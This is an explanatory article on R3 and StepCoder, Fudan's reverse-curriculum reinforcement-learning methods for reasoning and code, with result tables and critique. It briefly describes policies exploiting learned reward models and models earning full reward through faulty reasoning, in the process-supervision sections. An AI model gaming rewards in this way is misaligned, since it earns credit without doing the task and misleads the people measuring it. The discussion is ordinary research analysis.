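# R3 and StepCoder: Fudan NLP Group's reinforcement learning methods for reasoning and code

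## Why a right-or-wrong reward is hard to learn from, and the idea of starting near the end

R3 and StepCoder are two methods for training large language models by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and training strengthens whatever led to success. A group at Fudan University in Shanghai released both in February 2024. Dou, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *StepCoder*, trained a model to write programs. They posted the preprint on 2 February and published the paper that August at ACL, the main conference in computational linguistics. Xi, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Training Large Language Models for Reasoning through Reverse Curriculum Reinforcement Learning*, introduced R3, named for Reasoning, Reverse and Reinforcement, and applied it to written reasoning in mathematics, logic and reading comprehension. They posted the preprint on 8 February, with co-authors at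 ByteDance Research, and published the paper in July at ICML, a leading machine learning conference.

The two preprints share ten authors: Shihan Dou, Zhiheng Xi, Rui Zheng, Wei Shen, Xiaoran Fan, Yuhao Zhou, Xiao Wang, Tao Gui, Qi Zhang and Xuanjing Huang. StepCoder no longer lists Shen in its ACL version. The ten belong to the Fudan NLP Lab, which Wu Lide founded more than forty years ago as one of the first in China to study natural language processing.

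R3 and StepCoder both address the difficulty of learning from a reward that only reports whether a final answer is right or a program passes its tests. This is easy to check, but a model rarely succeeds on a hard problem, and a failure doesn't show which step to fix. Both methods give the model the first part of a known correct solution, have it write the rest, and provide less help as it improves. R3 cuts the solution at points along the written reasoning, while StepCoder cuts it at the program's conditional statements.

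### How a language model learns from reward

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. In reinforcement learning terms, the state $s_t$ is the problem plus the tokens the model has written so far, and the action $a_t$ is the next token. The model is the policy, which gives each possible next token a probability, $\pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$, where θ stands for the model's parameters. One complete attempt is called a rollout, and when it ends, a checker returns a number called the reward.

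Training tries to raise the average reward. Policy gradient methods do this by sampling rollouts and then making the tokens in good ones more probable and the tokens in bad ones less so. The direction in which to move the parameters is

$$\nabla J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t A_t \, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)\right].$$

The gradient of the log-probability is the change to the parameters that would make token $a_t$ more likely in that state. It is multiplied by the advantage $A_t$, which measures how much better the outcome was than expected. A positive advantage raises the token's probability, a negative one lowers it, and an advantage of zero contributes no update.

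Both Fudan papers use proximal policy optimization (PPO). PPO trains a second network, the value network or critic, to predict the reward from each state, and uses those predictions to compute the advantages. It also limits how much one lucky batch can change the model. Once a token's probability has moved a certain distance from its value at sampling time, moving it further in the same direction no longer improves the training objective.

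There is a second brake, the KL penalty. Dou and colleagues maximise the average of

$$r - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(\hat{y} \mid x')}{\pi^{\text{ref}}(\hat{y} \mid x')},$$

where $x'$ is the prompt, $\hat{y}$ the program, and $\pi^{\text{ref}}$ a reference copy of the model from before the reinforcement learning. The further the policy drifts from that copy, the larger the deduction, and β sets the price.

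That starting model has usually been through supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains it to imitate correct worked solutions (demonstrations) token by token. SFT comes first because policy gradients can only strengthen what the model already does occasionally, so they can't help a model that never writes a correct program. Dou and colleagues also give this reason, and add that the problem persists after SFT because the models are still weak at code.

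### Rewarding the answer or rewarding the steps

Suppose a solution consists of steps $a_1, \dots, a_T$, each now a whole line of reasoning. Outcome supervision rewards only the end:

$$r_t = 0 \ \text{ for } t < T, \qquad r_T = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if the final answer is correct} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

Process supervision scores every step:

$$r_t = R(s_{t-1}, a_t) \ \text{ for every } t,$$

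where R is usually a reward model, a separate network that learned from steps labelled right or wrong.

Outcome supervision takes little labeling effort, and a test suite or an answer key is fairly hard to game, but the reward gives very little information about individual steps. If a ten-step solution has an arithmetic slip in step seven, it scores 0, and the six correct steps before the slip are penalized too. A solution that reaches the right number despite its mistakes scores 1, which rewards the mistakes along with the correct steps.

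Working out which actions earned the result is called the credit assignment problem. PPO's value network is meant to solve it, but *VinePPO* (2024) reports that the network does this poorly in practice. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a popular later algorithm, drops the value network. It samples several rollouts for the same problem, compares each one's reward with the group's average, and gives every token in a rollout the same advantage. This is still normal practice. *Credit Assignment with Resets in Language Model Reasoning* (Samanta, Magesh and colleagues, 2026) describes current methods as spreading a single outcome reward uniformly over all tokens.

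Process supervision locates the error, but it requires people to label a great many steps. The resulting reward model only approximates good reasoning and can have its own biases. A policy trained against it for long enough will tend to find text that the reward model scores too highly.

Handwritten intermediate rewards can also teach the wrong behavior. *Reverse Curriculum Generation for Reinforcement Learning* (Florensa, Held and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a robot arm that has to put a ring onto a peg. If the reward grows as the ring gets closer to the bottom of the peg, the arm learns to set the ring down next to the peg and never learns to lift it over the top first. Intermediate rewards are hard even to define for programs, because the tests can't run until the whole program is written.

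### How quickly the odds shrink

The argument for giving the model part of the solution rests on a small calculation, set out most plainly in *RL for Reasoning by Adaptively Revealing Rationales* (Amani, Lotfi and colleagues, 2025). Suppose a task has n steps, all of which must be right, and the model gets each one right with probability p. The attempt then succeeds with probability $p^n$, so the first reward takes about $p^{-n}$ attempts on average. At p = 0.5, the chance of success is 1 in 1,024 with ten steps and about 1 in a million with twenty. Better models have the same problem on longer tasks. At p = 0.9, ten steps succeed 35% of the time, but fifty succeed only about once in 200 attempts.

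Dou and colleagues make the same argument for programs, treating conditional statements as the steps. The chance of writing a correct program is proportional to the product of the chances of completing each conditional, and harder specifications tend to need more conditionals.

If the model makes eight attempts at the ten-step problem, the chance that even one succeeds is under 1%. Otherwise, all eight score 0, so none is better than the group's average and every advantage is zero. Setlur, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reuse your FLOPs*, describe this stall on hard mathematics problems, where the computer keeps generating rollouts but the model learns nothing from them.

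The calculation oversimplifies, and Amani and colleagues call their version idealized. Real solutions do not divide neatly into steps, a model can sometimes notice and repair a mistake, and there may be several routes to the answer. Some steps are also much harder than others. For five problems, Setlur and colleagues plotted the model's accuracy against the share of a correct solution it was given. Accuracy stayed near zero until that share included a key idea, such as the lemma needed to solve the problem, and then jumped. In such cases, the model fails mainly because it is unlikely to produce that one step, and the routine steps matter much less.

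### Learning the end first

Researchers in robotics and video games faced this problem years before it arose with language models. Florensa and colleagues trained simulated robots with a reverse curriculum, a sequence of training tasks that begins next to the goal and works outwards. Training started with the task already done, for example with a ring at the bottom of a peg. Short bursts of random movement from there produced nearby starting positions, from which the goal was easy to reach again. The algorithm kept the positions from which the robot succeeded sometimes but not always, trained on those, and made further random moves from them to find slightly harder ones. It also kept some older starting positions in the mix so that the robot would not forget how to reach the goal from them.

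Salimans and Chen (2018), in *Learning Montezuma's Revenge from a Single Demonstration*, brought in the use of a recorded solution, which R3 and StepCoder rely on. Montezuma's Revenge is an Atari game notorious for its sparse reward. To get the first key, the player must climb down a ladder and a rope, take another ladder, jump over a skull and climb up again. Random play earns a reward about once in half a million steps. Salimans and Chen recorded one good playthrough, then started the agent right in front of the key, where it needed only a single jump to get it. Once the agent could do that reliably, they moved the start back to the middle of the ladder, then to the near side of the skull, and so on to the beginning. In the full run, the start moved back whenever at least 20% of attempts matched the demonstration's score on the remaining stretch.

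The agent scored 74,500 points, against 71,500 for the demonstration. It did more than copy, since it collected extra diamonds and used a reappearing key that the researchers had not known about. Training it took 128 GPUs two weeks. Hosu and Rebedea had earlier restarted games from demonstration states without gradually moving the starting point backwards. Salimans and Chen found that restarting gave no benefit without this gradual movement.

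The same arithmetic shows why this works. With ten steps at p = 0.5, a model shown the first nine succeeds half the time and learns the last step quickly. When it is shown only the first eight, it faces one new step followed by one it already knows, so it again succeeds about half the time. If every learned step became perfectly reliable, each of the ten stages would need about two attempts for a first success, or about 20 in total, compared with 1,024 for the direct approach. Actual learning takes more than one success per stage, but each extra step now adds to the number of attempts instead of doubling it.

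Whether that growth is linear depends on what one counts. OpenAI's 2018 blog post *Learning Montezuma's Revenge from a single demonstration*, which preceded the paper, describes learning time as growing linearly with the number of actions. Salimans and Chen state in the paper that it grows quadratically, and they confirm this in a toy game in which one wrong move sends the player off a cliff. The number of stages grows linearly, but attempts get longer as the start moves back. In the ten-step example, the model writes about 110 steps, against roughly 10,000 for the direct approach. The quadratic figure is probably fairer for a language model, because its computation goes into tokens, and quadratic growth is still much slower than exponential growth.

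Setlur and colleagues have since proved a version of this for language models, showing that on some problems ordinary training needs exponentially many samples while training from partial solutions needs only polynomially many. This is a worst-case result, so it does not establish how often the gap occurs in real problems.

A reverse curriculum also gives some information about where errors lie. If a model usually succeeds with six steps revealed and usually fails with five, it probably goes wrong at the sixth step, and finding this out requires no step labels. Xi and colleagues build on this when they describe R3 as getting the benefits of process supervision from outcome rewards alone. The signal is clearest when the model has little left to write. Du, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Depth Before Breadth* that moving the start back makes the attempts longer, so the single reward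 at the end again has to cover many actions.

### What has to be true for this to work

The method needs a demonstration. Florensa and colleagues needed only a single example of a finished state, because a robot can wander away from that state and find its way back. In text, the state of a half-written solution is everything written so far, so a finished state is a complete correct solution, which is already a demonstration. The model also can't move backwards from it, because it can only add tokens. For problems that nobody has solved, the solution must come from somewhere else. Setlur and colleagues, for instance, let the model keep trying until it succeeded once.

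Training must also be able to restart from any point along the demonstration. For a robot this mostly means working in simulation, and for a game it means access to saved states. For text it takes almost no extra work, because the trainer can put the first part of the solution after the problem and let the model continue. Matteson (2026), in *Re-feeding Is Not Replaying*, found that when a model reprocesses its own earlier text, rounding differences leave it in a slightly different internal state from the one it was in while writing. This is enough to disturb estimates of how much a single token mattered, but the disturbances roughly cancel on average. They hardly matter for a reverse curriculum, because the model usually did not write the demonstration and has no earlier internal state to recover. Restarting is harder when a model acts on something outside the text, such as a web shop, because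 that must also be returned to its earlier state.

A reverse curriculum works only if the model has a reasonable chance of getting each new step right. When the model starts from the beginning, its chance of success is the product of its chances at every step, which can be tiny. The curriculum lets it learn one step at a time, but this doesn't help with a step that is itself very unlikely. If the model has a one-in-a-million chance of producing the key lemma in a proof, starting just before the lemma is nearly as hopeless as starting from the beginning.

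The assumption most open to doubt is that skill at late steps carries over to earlier starts. One reason is that the model may not perform the learned steps reliably. If it gets each one right 90% of the time instead of always, it succeeds 19% of the time in the final stage of the ten-step problem, which is still often enough to learn from. With fifty steps, it succeeds only about 1 time in 350, because the chance of success again falls exponentially with the number of steps.

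The other part is generalization. A model that writes its own opening will not reproduce the demonstration's wording and may choose a different method, so it reaches the later steps with earlier work it has not seen in training. In Salimans and Chen's games, the agent could likewise almost never reach the exact states it had trained from. It coped with similar states in Montezuma's Revenge but did much worse in Gravitar and Pitfall, possibly because those games are visually harder to make out. Language models may generalize better. Setlur and colleagues trained only on problems with part of the solution revealed, and performance on the same problems with nothing revealed rose substantially. Du and colleagues still consider it a weakness that all the starting points lie on the demonstration's path, since this limits practice in the situations a model reaches on its own.

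## R3: training on partly completed reasoning

Xi and colleagues illustrate R3 with a school arithmetic problem. Julie is reading a 120-page book. She read 12 pages yesterday and twice as many today, and tomorrow she wants to read half of what remains. The worked solution has four lines: 24 pages today, 36 pages so far, 84 pages left, 42 pages tomorrow. Plain outcome-supervised training gives the model the question and checks whether its final answer is 42. R3 does this too, but it also gives the model the question with the first one, two or three lines of the solution and has it continue, again checking only the final answer.

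### From demonstrations to training examples

Training starts with SFT on the demonstrations. Xi and colleagues then pick M starting points in each demonstration, usually five or six. They place these at line breaks if the demonstration has them and at even intervals if it doesn't. Each starting point produces one training example, which contains the question and the demonstration up to that point. The earliest starting point reveals none of the demonstration, so its example contains only the question.

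The model writes the rest of the solution, and a checker scores the answer:

$$r = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if the answer is correct} \\ \varepsilon & \text{if it is wrong but is a number} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

The small reward ε applies only to mathematics, where it makes the reward less sparse by giving some credit for an answer of the right kind. Xi and colleagues set it to 0.2 on GSM8K, which contains school word problems, and to 0.1 on SVAMP, which has simpler ones. They also subtract the KL penalty at every token. Its weight β is 0.05 for written mathematics, 0.01 when the model answers with a program, and 0.3 for the other tasks.

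PPO then updates the model. If $s_k$ is the question plus the first k tokens of the demonstration, the update follows the usual policy gradient, except that the sum begins at the cut:

$$\nabla J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{s_k}\,\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t \ge k} A_t \, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)\right].$$

The revealed tokens serve only as context. The model didn't write them, so this update neither strengthens nor weakens them.

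The final version of R3 pools the examples from all M starting points and trains the model on them together. Xi and colleagues' abstract instead describes a starting point that slides gradually from the end of the demonstration to its beginning, as in the Montezuma's Revenge experiment. They also built that version, which they call staged RL, but their main results come from the pooled one.

Xi and colleagues made the change because accuracy on GSM8K dropped sharply whenever staged training moved on to a new stage. They suggest that the model overfits to the simple patterns of the early stages and then forgets part of what it has learned. The staged algorithm lacks two safeguards from earlier work. Florensa and colleagues kept some older starting positions in training, and Salimans and Chen moved the start back only after enough successes. A more careful schedule might therefore have done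 better. Amani and colleagues conclude that R3, though presented as a curriculum, amounts to static data augmentation.

### What mixing does to the odds

If a model gets each step of a five-step solution right 30% of the time, it succeeds from the beginning in $0.3^5$ = 0.24% of attempts, about one in 400. It succeeds 30% of the time with four steps revealed, 9% with three, 2.7% with two and 0.81% with one. The average over the five starting points is 8.6%, about one attempt in twelve.

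About 70% of those successes come from the easiest starting point and fewer than 1% from the full problem, so at first the model mostly learns the last step. Once that step is reliable, the start with two steps left succeeds 30% of the time instead of 9%. Mixed training can therefore still progress from easy to hard without a schedule. Some attempts are wasted, because a fifth go to the full problem while the model still almost never solves it, and another fifth go to the easiest start long after the model has mastered it. But the attempts are shorter on average. If the five steps are equally long, the average attempt covers three of them, so the model generates 40% less text than if it always started from the beginning.

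### The 2024 results

Xi and colleagues ran their main comparison on Llama2-7B, Meta's open model with seven billion parameters. Besides the two mathematics sets, they used two parts of BoardgameQA, which tests logical reasoning with contradictory information. They also used MNLI and SNLI, which test whether a model can tell if one sentence follows from another, and the RACE sets, which test reading comprehension. The table gives accuracy in percent.

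| Task | Test questions | SFT | Plain RL | Staged RL | R3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 1,319 | 41.55 | 44.67 | 47.69 | 50.49 |
| SVAMP | 1,000 | 58.40 | 57.30 | 61.00 | 64.40 |
| BoardgameQA, main | 800 | 62.50 | 65.50 | 67.00 | 67.75 |
| BoardgameQA, conflict | 800 | 57.25 | 58.15 | 58.60 | 59.35 |
| MNLI | 130 | 65.38 | 66.15 | 67.69 | 72.31 |
| SNLI | 125 | 68.00 | 69.60 | 68.00 | 72.80 |
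| RACE, high school | 200 | 60.50 | 61.50 | 63.00 | 68.50 |
| RACE, middle school | 200 | 68.00 | 69.00 | 69.50 | 71.50 |
| Average as published | | 60.19 | 61.48 | 62.81 | 65.62 |

R3 came first on all eight tasks, with an average lead of 4.1 points over plain RL and 5.4 over SFT. (The eight R3 scores average 65.89, which differs from the published average, so either that average or one of the scores is slightly wrong.) Staged RL beat plain RL on seven tasks, but by only 1.3 points on average. More than two thirds of R3's advantage over plain RL therefore came from mixing the starting points.

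In a second experiment, the models answered GSM8K questions by writing short Python programs to compute the answers. Compared again with plain RL, R3 raised the score from 66.1 to 69.3 with Galactica, from 63.1 to 68.9 with Llama2-7B and from 70.7 to 74.2 with CodeLlama-7B. It also added about four points to two models that other researchers had already fine-tuned on extra data. A score of 74.2 was good for a 7B model in early 2024. Xi and colleagues quote 78.0 for GPT-3.5-Turbo, and GPT-4 had already reached 97.0.

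### Which parts of the recipe matter

Xi and colleagues tried between three and seven starting points on three tasks and found that the benefit levelled off at five or six. The choice still affected the score on the high-school RACE set, where R3 got 65.0 with five starting points and 68.5 with six. The main table uses the higher score, and with five starting points R3's lead over plain RL on that set would have been half as large.

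Xi and colleagues also tested whether a success from a harder starting point should earn more. If T is the length of the demonstration and k the length of the revealed part, the share the model still has to write is $\mu = (T-k)/T$. They set the reward for a correct answer to μ, μ² or √μ, and also tried a discount that shrinks the reward as the remaining part gets longer. Every variant did worse than equal rewards, with GSM8K scores falling from 50.5 to between 41.9 and 45.1, and they concluded that all starting points should count equally.

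The lower GSM8K scores may have a simpler explanation. With five evenly spaced starting points, the reward for a correct answer from the easiest one is 0.2 under the first formula and 0.04 under the second. If ε stayed at 0.2, the reward for a wrong number would have been equal to that for the right answer under the first formula and five times as large under the second. This can't explain the drops on MNLI and RACE, where there is no ε, but those amount to only a handful of questions each.

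R3 needed less data than plain RL to reach the same accuracy. Trained on 40% of the GSM8K data, it scored 44.7, the same as plain RL trained on all of it. It matched plain RL with 20% of the data on MNLI and with somewhere between 40% and 60% on the main part of BoardgameQA.

The most informative ablation removed one starting point at a time. Without the easiest fifth of the training examples, the GSM8K score fell from 50.5 to 48.9. Without the hardest fifth, where the model has the most left to write, it fell to 44.7, which erased R3's advantage. The three other tasks showed the same trend, and on MNLI and BoardgameQA, R3 scored about the same as SFT without the hardest examples. Practice on long stretches of reasoning appears to be essential, while practice on short stretches near the end seems to add little.

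That is odd if R3 works mainly by making a sparse reward easier to reach, because the easiest starting points supply most of the early successes. But the reward on these tasks was not very sparse. After SFT, Llama2-7B already solved 41.55% of the GSM8K test problems from scratch. In the five-step example, this corresponds to getting each step right about 84% of the time, and mixing the starting points then raises the average success rate only from 42% to 61%. On MNLI, which offers three possible answers, a blind guess earns the reward about a third of the time. So these experiments hardly test problems that the model almost never solves, where the arithmetic most favours a reverse curriculum.

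### How far to trust the margins

R3's lead on GSM8K depends heavily on two settings. The score of 50.5 belongs to ε = 0.2 and β = 0.05. Xi and colleagues changed one setting at a time and got the following:

| Change | GSM8K accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 50.5 |
| No KL penalty (β = 0) | 46.6 |
| Stronger KL penalty (β = 0.1) | 44.1 |
| No partial reward (ε = 0) | 44.6 |
| ε = 0.1 | 45.9 |
| ε = 0.3 | 45.4 |

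Plain RL scored 44.67, so any of these changes removes at least two thirds of R3's lead, and two of them put R3 marginally behind. Xi and colleagues write that R3 still beats plain RL without the partial reward, but the scores they report are tied. The result at ε = 0.2 is also suspicious, because it is about five points better than the results at the values on either side. Either the method has a narrow optimum or 50.5 was partly a lucky run, and there is no way to tell because the paper gives only one figure per trained model. Several runs of both methods, with an equally thorough search for good settings for plain RL, would settle it. The results on the other tasks look less fragile. On MNLI and the high-school RACE set, R3 stayed ahead of plain RL at every KL weight tested.

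For the reinforcement learning methods, Xi and colleagues report the best performance during training, which ran for 50 passes through the data for mathematics and five for the other tasks. They list only training and test sets, so they presumably chose the best result by test score, which makes these numbers somewhat too high. This does not necessarily favour R3 over plain RL, because plain RL fluctuated more in their runs and taking the maximum inflates the score of a less stable method more.

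Four of the eight tasks have test sets of 200 questions or fewer. R3's lead over plain RL is 8 questions out of 130 on MNLI, 4 out of 125 on SNLI, and 14 and 5 out of 200 on the two RACE sets. With 130 questions, the standard error of a single score is about four percentage points. The two BoardgameQA sets are larger, but R3's leads on them are no bigger than one standard error of the difference. R3 leads by about three standard errors only on GSM8K and SVAMP, and that calculation leaves out variation between training runs. The evidence that R3 improved on plain RL in these experiments therefore comes mostly from arithmetic word problems.

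R3 can also be compared with *ReFT* (Luong, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), which came out a month earlier and trained models with SFT followed by plain PPO, without revealing any part of a solution. Xinbo Zhang and Peng Sun of ByteDance co-authored both papers. In the GSM8K program experiments, both papers used 7,356 demonstrations and the same KL weight. *ReFT* reached 75.28 with CodeLlama-7B, slightly above R3's 74.2 and well above the 70.7 that Xi and colleagues report for plain RL. With Galactica, *ReFT* reached 68.91, compared with 69.3 for R3 and 66.1 for Xi and colleagues' plain RL baseline.

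The main difference is that Luong and colleagues trained for 300 passes through the data and Xi and colleagues for 50. (The gap may be smaller in practice, because one pass through R3's pooled examples visits each problem five or six times.) This suggests that R3's baseline was still improving when training stopped, and that on these problems R3 reaches a given accuracy sooner but doesn't end up with a higher one. Faster training is useful, but it is a more modest result than solving problems that plain RL can't.

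R3 seems to be more stable than Luong and colleagues' method. When Luong and colleagues removed the KL penalty, their model's accuracy collapsed to zero, while R3 without the penalty still scored 46.6. Xi and colleagues suggest that R3 is more stable because the model doesn't always have to explore from scratch. The two tests used different base models and answer formats, so the comparison is only suggestive.

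### The claim to match process supervision

In places, Xi and colleagues claim less than the full benefits of process supervision for R3, calling its signals "approximately step-by-step". This description has some merit. Suppose the model is given the first two lines of the solution to Julie's problem and answers 40. The given lines are correct, so the mistake must be in what the model wrote afterwards. R3 attributes the error only to those tokens, whereas plain RL would attribute it to all four lines.

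Within the part that the model writes, however, R3 assigns credit as plain RL does. If the model has two lines left and gets the second one wrong, the correct first line shares the penalty. From the earliest starting point, R3 is identical to plain RL, and the ablation shows that removing these long attempts hurts it most. *The Critical Horizon* (2026) distinguishes outcome supervision from process supervision by whether the learner receives a validity label for each step. By this standard R3 is outcome supervision with a better choice of starting points, because only the steps in the demonstration have been vouched for and the model's own steps are never graded.

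This matters most when a wrong argument leads to a right answer. Xi and colleagues print a sample solution to a problem about the price of popcorn that reaches the correct answer, $4, by stating that $15 − $19 = $4. An answer checker gives that full marks. Luong and colleagues had the same problem with multiple-choice mathematics. Asked for the area of a rhombus, their model calculated 172, which was wrong and not among the options, and then picked the correct option, 198. They blamed such rewards for their weak results there when the models reasoned in words. Reinforcement learning improved on SFT by 4.1 points with CodeLlama-7B, but by less than 0.1 with Galactica. Once they removed the answer options, it improved on SFT by about five points with both models. They thought a process-based reward might fix the problem. R3 does not, because it rewards a continuation that reaches the right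 option through faulty reasoning, just as plain RL does.

R3 avoids two drawbacks of process supervision. It needs no step labels, and it has no learned reward model for the policy to exploit. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), an overview of the field, lists such exploitation as a danger of badly specified process rewards. But Xi and colleagues overstate the first advantage when they write that process supervision requires extensive manual annotation. Math-Shepherd and OmegaPRM label steps automatically, as *The Error You See Is Not the Error You Made* (2026) notes, and Xi and colleagues themselves cite Math-Shepherd, which came out in December 2023. R3 also needs a complete worked solution for every training problem, whereas plain RL needs only the final answer after SFT.

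More recent methods try to learn step judgments from final answers. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) has a model mark each step of a solution as right or wrong and then judge the final answer. The reward depends only on the final judgment, but the step marks also improve. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026) trains a reward model on final answers to learn which steps are responsible for the result, on the principle that a solution is only as good as its weakest step. Unlike R3, both methods produce a model that can grade model-written solutions.

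R3's experiments can't show whether it delivers the same improvement as process supervision. Xi and colleagues compared R3 with few-shot prompting, SFT and plain RL, but they never trained a model with step-by-step rewards. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), the best-known evidence for process supervision at the time, doesn't settle the question either. It found that reward models trained on step labels clearly beat those trained on outcomes, but it used them to choose among finished solutions, not to train the model that wrote them.

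## StepCoder: training on partly completed programs

Unlike written reasoning, a program can be parsed automatically to find every branch, and running it shows which lines were executed. StepCoder uses both properties. Its Curriculum of Code Completion Subtasks (CCCS) is a reverse curriculum that cuts reference programs at their conditional statements, and its Fine-Grained Optimization (FGO) excludes unexecuted code from the training update.

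### Cutting a program at its conditionals

CCCS starts from the correct program that the dataset supplies for each problem, which Dou and colleagues call the canonical solution. A parser converts it into an abstract syntax tree, a representation of how the statements nest, and lists the conditional statements in order. The model receives the problem and the reference code up to the start of one of these conditionals. It then writes the rest, including the condition itself. The trainer joins the two parts, runs the whole program on the unit tests and assigns a reward:

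$$r = \begin{cases} +1 & \text{if it passes every test} \\ -0.3 & \text{if it fails any test} \\ -0.6 & \text{if it crashes while running} \\ -1 & \text{if it does not compile.} \end{cases}$$

PPO updates the model on the code it wrote. As in R3, the revealed code serves only as context.

A program with E conditionals gets $\lceil\sqrt{E}\,\rceil$ stages, and the starting point moves back by $\lceil E / \lceil\sqrt{E}\,\rceil \rceil$ conditionals each stage. A program with nine conditionals therefore gets three stages, three conditionals apart. The first stage starts at position 6, with six conditionals revealed and three left to write. The second starts at position 3, and the third at position 0, where the prompt contains only the problem. A program with a single conditional has one stage, which reveals none of the solution.

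Dou and colleagues chose these larger jumps to speed up training. How many extra attempts the jumps require depends on how hard each conditional is. If the model gets each of the nine right half the time, and earlier stages become fully reliable, each stage needs about eight attempts for a first success, or 24 in total. Moving back one conditional at a time would need 18, only six fewer. If the model gets each one right only a fifth of the time, the larger jumps need about 375 attempts and the single steps about 45, while starting from scratch would take about two million.

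The starting point for each problem moves back one stage when the model's running pass rate on that problem, ρ, exceeds a threshold. ρ begins at 0 and returns to 0 after each move. After each attempt, the trainer changes ρ to $(1-\alpha)\rho + \alpha$ if the program passed every test and to $(1-\alpha)\rho$ if it didn't, so recent attempts count most. Dou and colleagues don't give their values for α and the threshold, but with α = 0.1 and a threshold of 0.5, the model would need at least seven successes on a problem before its starting point moved.

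Since problems advance independently, a single batch can contain both early and late starting points. This may avoid the drops in accuracy that occurred in R3's staged version whenever it changed stage. But if the model never reaches the threshold on a problem, it never attempts that problem from the beginning.

The published algorithm has a misprint in the line that moves the starting point. The line sets the next stage to min(c − 1, 0), where c is the current stage number, counting down to 0. As written, it would move the nine-conditional problem from position 6 straight to position 0 and then to negative positions. Dou and colleagues must have meant max(c − 1, 0), but the misprint is in both the preprint and the ACL version. They link to a GitHub repository, *APPS_Plus* by Ablustrund (2024), but its README mentions only the dataset, not any training code.

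Conditionals are easy to find, but they don't always mark the hard part of a program. One problem in the dataset is to count the ways to delete letters from a string S so that a string T remains. The 16-line reference program first removes letters that don't occur in T, then sets up a table of partial counts and fills it in. It has two "if" statements, one in the filtering step and one in the rule for filling the table. If these are the conditionals that count, the model writes only the last five lines in the first stage, with the table already set up, and the whole program in the next. The main idea is to use such a table, but no stage starts between the filtering step and the table's setup, so the model gets no intermediate practice at it.

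### Updating only the code that ran

FGO deals with code that the tests never run. In an example from Dou and colleagues, one test input runs only 75% of a reference program. The other 25% could contain anything that compiles, and the result on that input would almost always be the same. Plain PPO would still reinforce or penalize the code that didn't run. FGO multiplies each token's contribution to the policy gradient by a mask, which is 1 if the token belongs to code that ran in the tests and 0 if it doesn't.

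Suppose a program should charge $15 to ship parcels over 20 kg and $5 for all others, but every test uses a light parcel. If the model writes 51 instead of 15, the program still passes. Plain PPO then makes the mistake more likely, while FGO leaves its probability unchanged. That is an improvement, but correcting the mistake would require a test with a heavy parcel.

Now suppose one test does use a 30 kg parcel, and the model has written the condition as "over 200 kg". The line that charges $15 is correct, but the wrong condition keeps it from running. FGO handles this case well too, because it penalizes the condition, which ran, and not the skipped line.

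Unexecuted code can still affect the reward, because a language model writes from left to right and a branch that never runs is part of the context for everything after it. If a muddled branch leads the model to write a wrong line further down, the branch contributed to the failure. Masking unexecuted code therefore removes a real part of the policy gradient along with a lot of noise. This is probably worthwhile when tests skip large blocks of code, but Dou and colleagues don't report how much model-written code FGO masked in practice.

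It is also unclear what FGO does after a compile error, a case neither the paper nor the README covers. Nothing runs, so by the published definition every mask value is 0 and the −1 reward has no effect on the policy through this update. Dou and colleagues may have made an exception. The gap probably mattered little for their model, because their plot of test results shows compile errors below 1% even before reinforcement learning.

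A more serious limitation is that FGO can't distinguish between lines that ran. If one of twenty executed lines is wrong, FGO penalizes all twenty. Kumar, Kumar and Gupta (2026), in *Execution-Grounded Credit Assignment for GRPO in Code Generation*, argue that this is now the usual situation, because better models mostly write programs that run to completion but get some detail wrong. They slightly overstate the point by writing that all tokens in such programs are executed, since a program can finish without taking every branch.

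### APPS+

Both components need correct reference programs and tests. Dou and colleagues took theirs from APPS, a 2021 collection of problems from programming websites such as Codeforces and Kattis, and found many faulty entries. Some had no inputs, outputs or reference program, and others had reference programs that didn't run or didn't produce the expected output. They removed incomplete entries, standardized the input and output formats, and ran the tests on every remaining problem. They reviewed mismatches by hand and either corrected the expected output or dropped the problem.

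The resulting dataset, APPS+, has 7,456 problems: 2,850 introductory, 4,020 at job-interview level and 586 from competitions. (The ACL version gives the total as 7,413 in one place, but its breakdown adds up to 7,456. The README also gives 7,413, but its breakdown adds up to 7,053.) The average reference program is 21.9 lines long. About a quarter of the problems went into a validation set and another quarter into a test set, leaving roughly 3,800 for training.

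Each APPS+ problem has only about three tests on average, which Dou and colleagues list as a limitation. They hoped to raise the average to more than ten. With so few tests, a wrong program can earn the full reward by luck, and CCCS may then move the starting point back too soon. Having few tests also leaves more code unexecuted, so FGO masks more code on APPS+ than it would on a dataset with more tests.

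### The 2024 results

Dou and colleagues trained DeepSeek-Coder-Instruct-6.7B, an open code model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, with 16 rollouts per problem. They compared StepCoder with plain PPO and with two earlier methods that they retrained on the same model and data. PPOCoder, from *Execution-based Code Generation using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023), combines compiler feedback with scores for how closely the program matches reference code in syntax and meaning, but gives this reward only after the whole program is written. *RLTF* (2023) penalizes the segments where errors occur and reduces the penalty for programs that pass more of the tests.

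The table shows pass@1, the percentage of problems a model solves when it generates one program per problem. The models did not train on HumanEval or MBPP, two standard sets of short Python problems.

| Method | APPS+ introductory | APPS+ interview | APPS+ competition | APPS+ overall | HumanEval | MBPP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 49.4 | 18.7 | 3.6 | 29.2 | 78.0 | 64.2 |
| SFT on APPS+ | 50.1 | 19.0 | 6.4 | 29.8 | 55.5 | 54.8 |
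| Plain PPO | 53.7 | 20.1 | 5.0 | 31.7 | 78.0 | 65.0 |
| PPOCoder | 54.4 | 20.3 | 6.4 | 32.1 | 76.8 | 63.8 |
| RLTF | 55.1 | 20.8 | 6.4 | 32.7 | 76.8 | 65.2 |
| FGO without CCCS | 58.7 | 21.7 | 7.1 | 34.6 | – | – |
| CCCS without FGO | 58.4 | 23.3 | 8.6 | 35.5 | – | – |
| StepCoder | 59.7 | 23.5 | 8.6 | 36.1 | 78.7 | 67.0 |

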